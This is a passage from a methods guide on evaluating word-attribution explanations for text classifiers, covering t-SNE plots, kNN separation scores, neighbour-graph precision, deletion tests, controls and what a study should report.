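The researchers then made t-SNE plots of some of these vectors. In some cases the probe was accurate, but the plot showed the two classes mixed in a single cloud. They conclude that testers should always run a probe before looking for clusters in a t-SNE plot, because two classes can be separable without forming visible groups.

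They also showed how to get visible clusters from data that had none, by choosing which sentences to plot:

1. Find the two sentences from opposite classes whose vectors are farthest apart, and use them as seeds.
2. From each class, take the quarter of the sentences closest to their own seed.
3. Add the quarter farthest from the other class's seed.
4. Run t-SNE on the selected sentences only.

The two quarters can overlap, so this selection keeps at most half of the data. Applying it to the ambiguity vectors with 58 percent accuracy turned a shapeless plot into one with visible clusters for the two classes, which a random half of the data would not have done.

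This is weaker evidence against t-SNE than it seems, because the selection algorithm chooses sentences by their distances in the full space. The selected classes are probably better separated there too, and t-SNE may have drawn them correctly. The experiment is better evidence that the choice of sentences can make classes look more separated. A tester who plots only long posts, or only correctly classified ones, could cause a similar effect by accident.

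### Can clear clusters come with low accuracy?

Bhattacharya and colleagues say three combinations are possible: clusters with high accuracy, no clusters with high accuracy, and no clusters with low accuracy. They say the fourth, clear clusters with low accuracy, is impossible if the classifier is properly optimised. This claim needs checking because t-SNE can show clusters that aren't in the data.

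If a t-SNE plot of newsgroup posts has twenty clusters, each containing posts from only one newsgroup, we could hide the labels of half the posts and correctly guess nearly all of them from the visible labels in the same clusters. This procedure is a classifier whose only inputs are the vectors and the visible labels, so the vectors must contain information about the class. t-SNE may have exaggerated the gaps between the clusters, but it doesn't use the labels, so spurious clusters would match the newsgroups only by chance.

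The impostor datasets of Bergam and colleagues don't refute the claim either. They keep the order of each point's neighbours, so their plots can show clear clusters when the silhouette score is low, but not when kNN accuracy is low.

The claim does fail in other situations:

- **The clusters don't match the classes.** One of the plots by Bhattacharya and colleagues has two clear clusters, but they don't correspond to the two classes.
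- **The classifier has the wrong form.** In the earlier example with space posts on both sides of the medical posts, the groups are pure, but the best linear classifier gets only 75 percent. Better optimisation can't fix that.
- **The plot and the score use different documents.** The selected half of the ambiguity sentences forms clusters, while a classifier for all of them may still be poor.
- **The tester chose the plot by looking at the labels.** With eight documents in two equal classes, two random clusters of four match the classes about 3 percent of the time. If someone tries twenty unrelated plots, the chance that at least one matches is about 44 percent.

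The claim is right when the clusters match the classes and the plot shows all the documents, using settings chosen in advance. Low accuracy is then a reason to check the classifier for mistakes. But for attribution methods, high accuracy only shows that the class can be predicted from the vectors, which may be due to label leakage or to words that are typical of the class but that the model ignored.

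### What each combination supports

| Pattern | What it supports | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One plot much clearer than another, small gap in kNN accuracy | The vectors differ in shape more than in how well they predict the class | A paired test on the same documents, and the silhouette score |
| Blurred plot, high score | The classes differ in ways the plot doesn't show | The neighbour graph, or more PCA components |
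| Clear plot and high score, but no better than the class-only control | The vectors contain the predicted class | A fixed target, and the misclassified documents |
| High separation, weak deletion effect | The vectors contain the topic; nothing yet shows that the model used the words | Keeping only the top words, and deleting more of them |
| Strong deletion effect, low separation | The model depends on the words, but they don't distinguish the classes well | Reading the words, and a model trained on text with gaps |

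In the newsgroup plots, element-wise LRP produced clear-cut clusters and element-wise SA produced looser ones, but their kNN accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. A kNN vote doesn't depend on how tight a cluster is, so the plots and the accuracies can both be correct. The plots are a reason to measure cluster tightness in the full space, but they don't show that LRP is much better.

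Arras and colleagues found that word-level LRP and SA gave plots of similar quality, and the accuracy gap was again under a point. But LRP did clearly better when the researchers deleted words. Someone who used only the plot and the score would have judged the two methods nearly equal and missed the best evidence for LRP.

**A blurred plot and a high score.** Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, offer a way to find out where the clusters went. Both t-SNE and UMAP work from a graph of weighted links between neighbours, and the researchers check this graph before any plotting, using two measures. Precision for a document $i$ is the weighted share of its links that go to its own class:

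$$P_i=\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{linked, same class}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j\ \text{linked}} w_{ij}}$$

A document's recall is the share of the documents in its class that it links to. If precision is low, the graph mixes the classes, and we can't expect any arrangement on the page to separate them. If precision is high and the plot is still blurred, the problem is probably how the method arranged the dots. Low recall can mean that the neighbourhoods are too small, which may break a class into pieces.

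kNN accuracy can hide low precision. Suppose a space post has ten neighbours with equal weights, four from sci.space and one each from six other groups. The vote is correct, but precision is only 0.4. If most posts are like this, kNN accuracy will be high and the plot will be blurred, and both will be right.

Recall is harder to judge on its own because its maximum is far below 1. With UMAP's default of 15 neighbours, a post is linked to at most about 30 others on average, including links that start from the other post. A newsgroup has about 375 test posts, so average recall can't exceed about 8 percent, even in a perfect graph. Recall is therefore more useful for comparing settings. PCA doesn't use a neighbour graph, so the equivalent check for a blurred PCA plot is how much variance the two axes keep and whether the classes separate along later components.

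If a class-only control, which gives each predicted class a random pattern, scores as high as the attribution method, the score can't be used to judge the method's word attributions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, ran a comparable control on tables of numbers. They turned explanations into predictors of the model's output, which for some methods required a smoothing step. To check whether smoothing alone could account for the results, they applied it directly to the model's predictions, without any explanations. Every explanation method did better than this control, so the explanations must have contributed something. An attribution method for text that doesn't beat its class-only control lacks this evidence.

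**High separation and a weak deletion effect.** Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, found a case close to this one in models that detect dementia from transcripts of speech. One model, called DAPF, adds a sentence about the patient's diagnosis to the transcript, with the diagnosis masked, and predicts the missing word. The comparison model is a standard BERT classifier. The researchers trained a probe to recover the diagnosis from the vector each model uses for its prediction. They also used Integrated Gradients to score the words, then masked the highest-scoring ones (deletion) and measured whether restoring them brought the prediction back (insertion). Positive effects are what good scores should produce:

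| | DAPF | Standard BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score (macro-F1) | 0.799 | 0.770 |
| Deletion effect, top 5% of tokens | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| Deletion effect, top 20% | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Insertion effect, top 5% | −0.019 | 0.037 |
| Insertion effect, top 20% | −0.035 | 0.081 |

The effects are changes in the predicted probability of dementia. With shuffled labels, the probe's score for DAPF fell to 0.470, so the vector does contain information about the diagnosis. But masking the words that supposedly supported a dementia prediction had almost no effect, and restoring them lowered the probability. Many of these words, such as "cookies" and "reach", came from the picture the patients were describing.

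The extra sentence alone can't explain the difference. A third model received the same sentence but made its prediction in the standard way, and its insertion effects were positive. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest that DAPF's decision depends on interactions that can't be neatly assigned to single words. The test set had only 48 transcripts, and the probe measured the model's own vector rather than a sum weighted by attribution scores. Still, the case shows that a model's internal vectors can separate the classes well even when the word scores fail to explain its decisions.

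Deletion may also have little effect when the scores are right, because other words in the post can support the same prediction. To check for this, the tester can keep only the top words and see whether the prediction stays the same, or continue deleting. If deletion has little effect however many words are removed, and the top words alone don't support the prediction either, the scores are probably wrong.

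**A strong deletion effect with low separation** is less worrying, because even faithful scores separate the classes poorly when a classifier relies on names such as "henry" or on words that several newsgroups share. But the tester should rule out damage to the text as the cause of the deletion effect, especially if the top words include many common ones such as "not" and "the".

Even when the plot, the separation score and the deletion test are all favourable, an attribution method may do no better than a list of words typical of each predicted class. It has to beat such a list before its scores count as evidence about individual documents.

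### An invented example with two methods

Suppose a tester compares two attribution methods on a newsgroup classifier that is 85 percent accurate. Vectors with equal weights give a kNN accuracy of 60 percent. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Projection plot | Clear clusters | Blurred |
| kNN accuracy, explaining the predicted class | 85% | 79% |
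| kNN accuracy, explaining one fixed class | 52% | 74% |
| Accuracy lost after deleting the ten top words | 12 points | 40 points |
| Accuracy lost after deleting ten random words | 5 points | 5 points |

Method A looks better in the first two rows, but most of its apparent success depends on the changing target class. Its 85 percent equals the classifier's own accuracy, which is about what a random pattern for each predicted class would achieve. With a fixed target, its score drops 33 points, to 8 points below equal weights.

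Method B loses only 5 points with a fixed target and stays 14 points above equal weights, so its weights contribute something beyond the choice of target. B also does much better on the deletion test, where removing its words lowers the classifier's score by 35 points more than removing random words does, compared with 7 points more for A. B's blurred plot is only weak evidence against it, because two axes can't show twenty classes well.

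B has the better case, but several further results could overturn it:

- **Typical words.** If deleting ten words from a list of words typical of the predicted class costs 38 points, B's 40 points say almost nothing about how the classifier handled a particular post.
- **Damage.** B may choose words whose removal breaks up many phrases. If its lead disappears with a surrogate model trained on text with gaps, the deletion result is doubtful.
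- **Sufficient words.** A may find words that are enough for the prediction but easy to replace. If the classifier keeps 80 percent accuracy on A's ten words alone and only 50 percent on B's, A is better for showing what evidence would be enough.
- **The fixed target.** A post about hockey contains little evidence for or against sci.space, so even faithful scores may give a poor vector when that is the target. The tester should repeat the comparison with other targets. If A recovers with most of them, the 52 percent was an accident of the choice.
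- **Tuning.** If B's developers chose its settings by deletion results, or B scores words by trying deletions, the deletion test is not independent evidence for it.

The number of documents matters too. Suppose there were only 100, and A's deletions spoiled 11 predictions that random deletion did not, while random deletion spoiled 4 that A's did not. The difference is 7 points, but an exact test on those 15 documents gives a p-value of about 0.12, so A's words might be no better than random ones. B's 35-point lead over random deletion would be hard to explain by chance even with so few documents.

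Which method is better also depends on the purpose. A's 85 percent is an advantage for sorting or searching posts, but B is the better choice for someone who wants to know which words the classifier relied on.

### Order of work

Controls should come before comparisons, because some measures can't distinguish a good explanation from a damaged one. Selbæk and Hammer degraded explanations by known amounts and checked whether six quality measures noticed. Infidelity failed to penalise explanations with shuffled contents, and two measures of how concentrated the scores are preferred damaged explanations to intact ones. Similarly, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) reports that two measures based on altering the input ranked random explanations particularly well. Neither study tested document vectors, but testers can apply the same check to text. A sensible order is:

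1. **Decide on the purpose, the target class, the documents and the settings.** Doing this before seeing any results prevents the tester from choosing whatever makes a favourite method look good.
2. **Run the controls.** Compute equal weights, TF-IDF, a random pattern for each predicted class and a list of typical words. Then shuffle a quarter, half and all of the attribution scores within each document. A measure that doesn't get worse as the damage increases can't help to choose between methods on this dataset.
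3. **Measure separation in the full space.** Use kNN accuracy and at least one measure that depends on the size of the gaps, such as the silhouette score. Compare methods document by document.
4. **Repeat the measurement with fixed targets**, and separately for the documents the classifier got wrong.
5. **Test the words on the classifier.** Delete the top words, keep only the top words, and do the same with random words and the typical-word list.
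6. **Draw the plots.** Use them to look for duplicates, wrong labels and classes that split into several groups. Then check anything unexpected by changing the documents and running the classifier again.

A tester who wants to explore the plots earlier can do so on a separate set of documents, so that the final comparison uses data that wasn't used to choose the settings.

For step 6, *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* suggests showing a row of plots ranging from the most typical run to the most unusual, or colouring each dot by how far it moves between runs. Testers can leave out some of the documents before each run instead of adding noise. This is safer for bag-of-words vectors of ones and zeros, because noise would turn them into vectors that no document could produce.

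### What to report

A short report should let another tester repeat the comparison. Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist, R1 to R10, in July 2026 for studies that use additive attributions, meaning scores that divide an output among the parts of the input. It overlaps only partly with what a study of document vectors needs:

| Item | What to state | Closest items in the checklist |
|---|---|---|
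| Target class | True, predicted or fixed; class score or probability | R1, which asks for the output being explained |
| Baselines | Equal weights and TF-IDF, on the same word vectors | None |
| Controls | Class-only pattern, shuffled scores, typical words, randomised model | R8, which asks for at least one randomisation check |
| Projection settings and seeds | Method, perplexity or number of neighbours, number of runs, documents left out; for PCA, the share of variance kept | R2 covers how scores are displayed and R7 covers random seeds, but for the attributions |
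| Full-space scores with uncertainty | Measure, k, number of documents, results by class, paired comparison | None; R7 covers uncertainty in the attributions |
| Deletion rule | Order and number of words, what replaces them, whether scores are recomputed, random control | R4 on what it means for a feature to be absent, and R9 on faithfulness |

The word "baseline" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. In R3 of the checklist, it is the reference input that an attribution method compares the document with, such as a text of blank tokens, while in a separation experiment it is usually a simpler weighting such as TF-IDF. A study may need to report both.

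Unlike the short list, the checklist also covers the path or sampling method behind the scores, the mathematical guarantees that the method satisfies, a measure of stability and the method's known failure modes. Testers should include these when they publish, since two versions of Integrated Gradients with different reference inputs may produce different document vectors. But a study could satisfy all ten items and still show a t-SNE plot without its perplexity, or a kNN accuracy without a class-only control. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

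When two methods disagree, the tester should first make sure that both explain the same output and divide the text into the same units, then compare their reference inputs and their definitions of a missing word, and then estimate any sampling error. The tester should report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches. LRP and SA would not meet these conditions because they divide up different quantities, so the tester has to decide which quantity answers the question.
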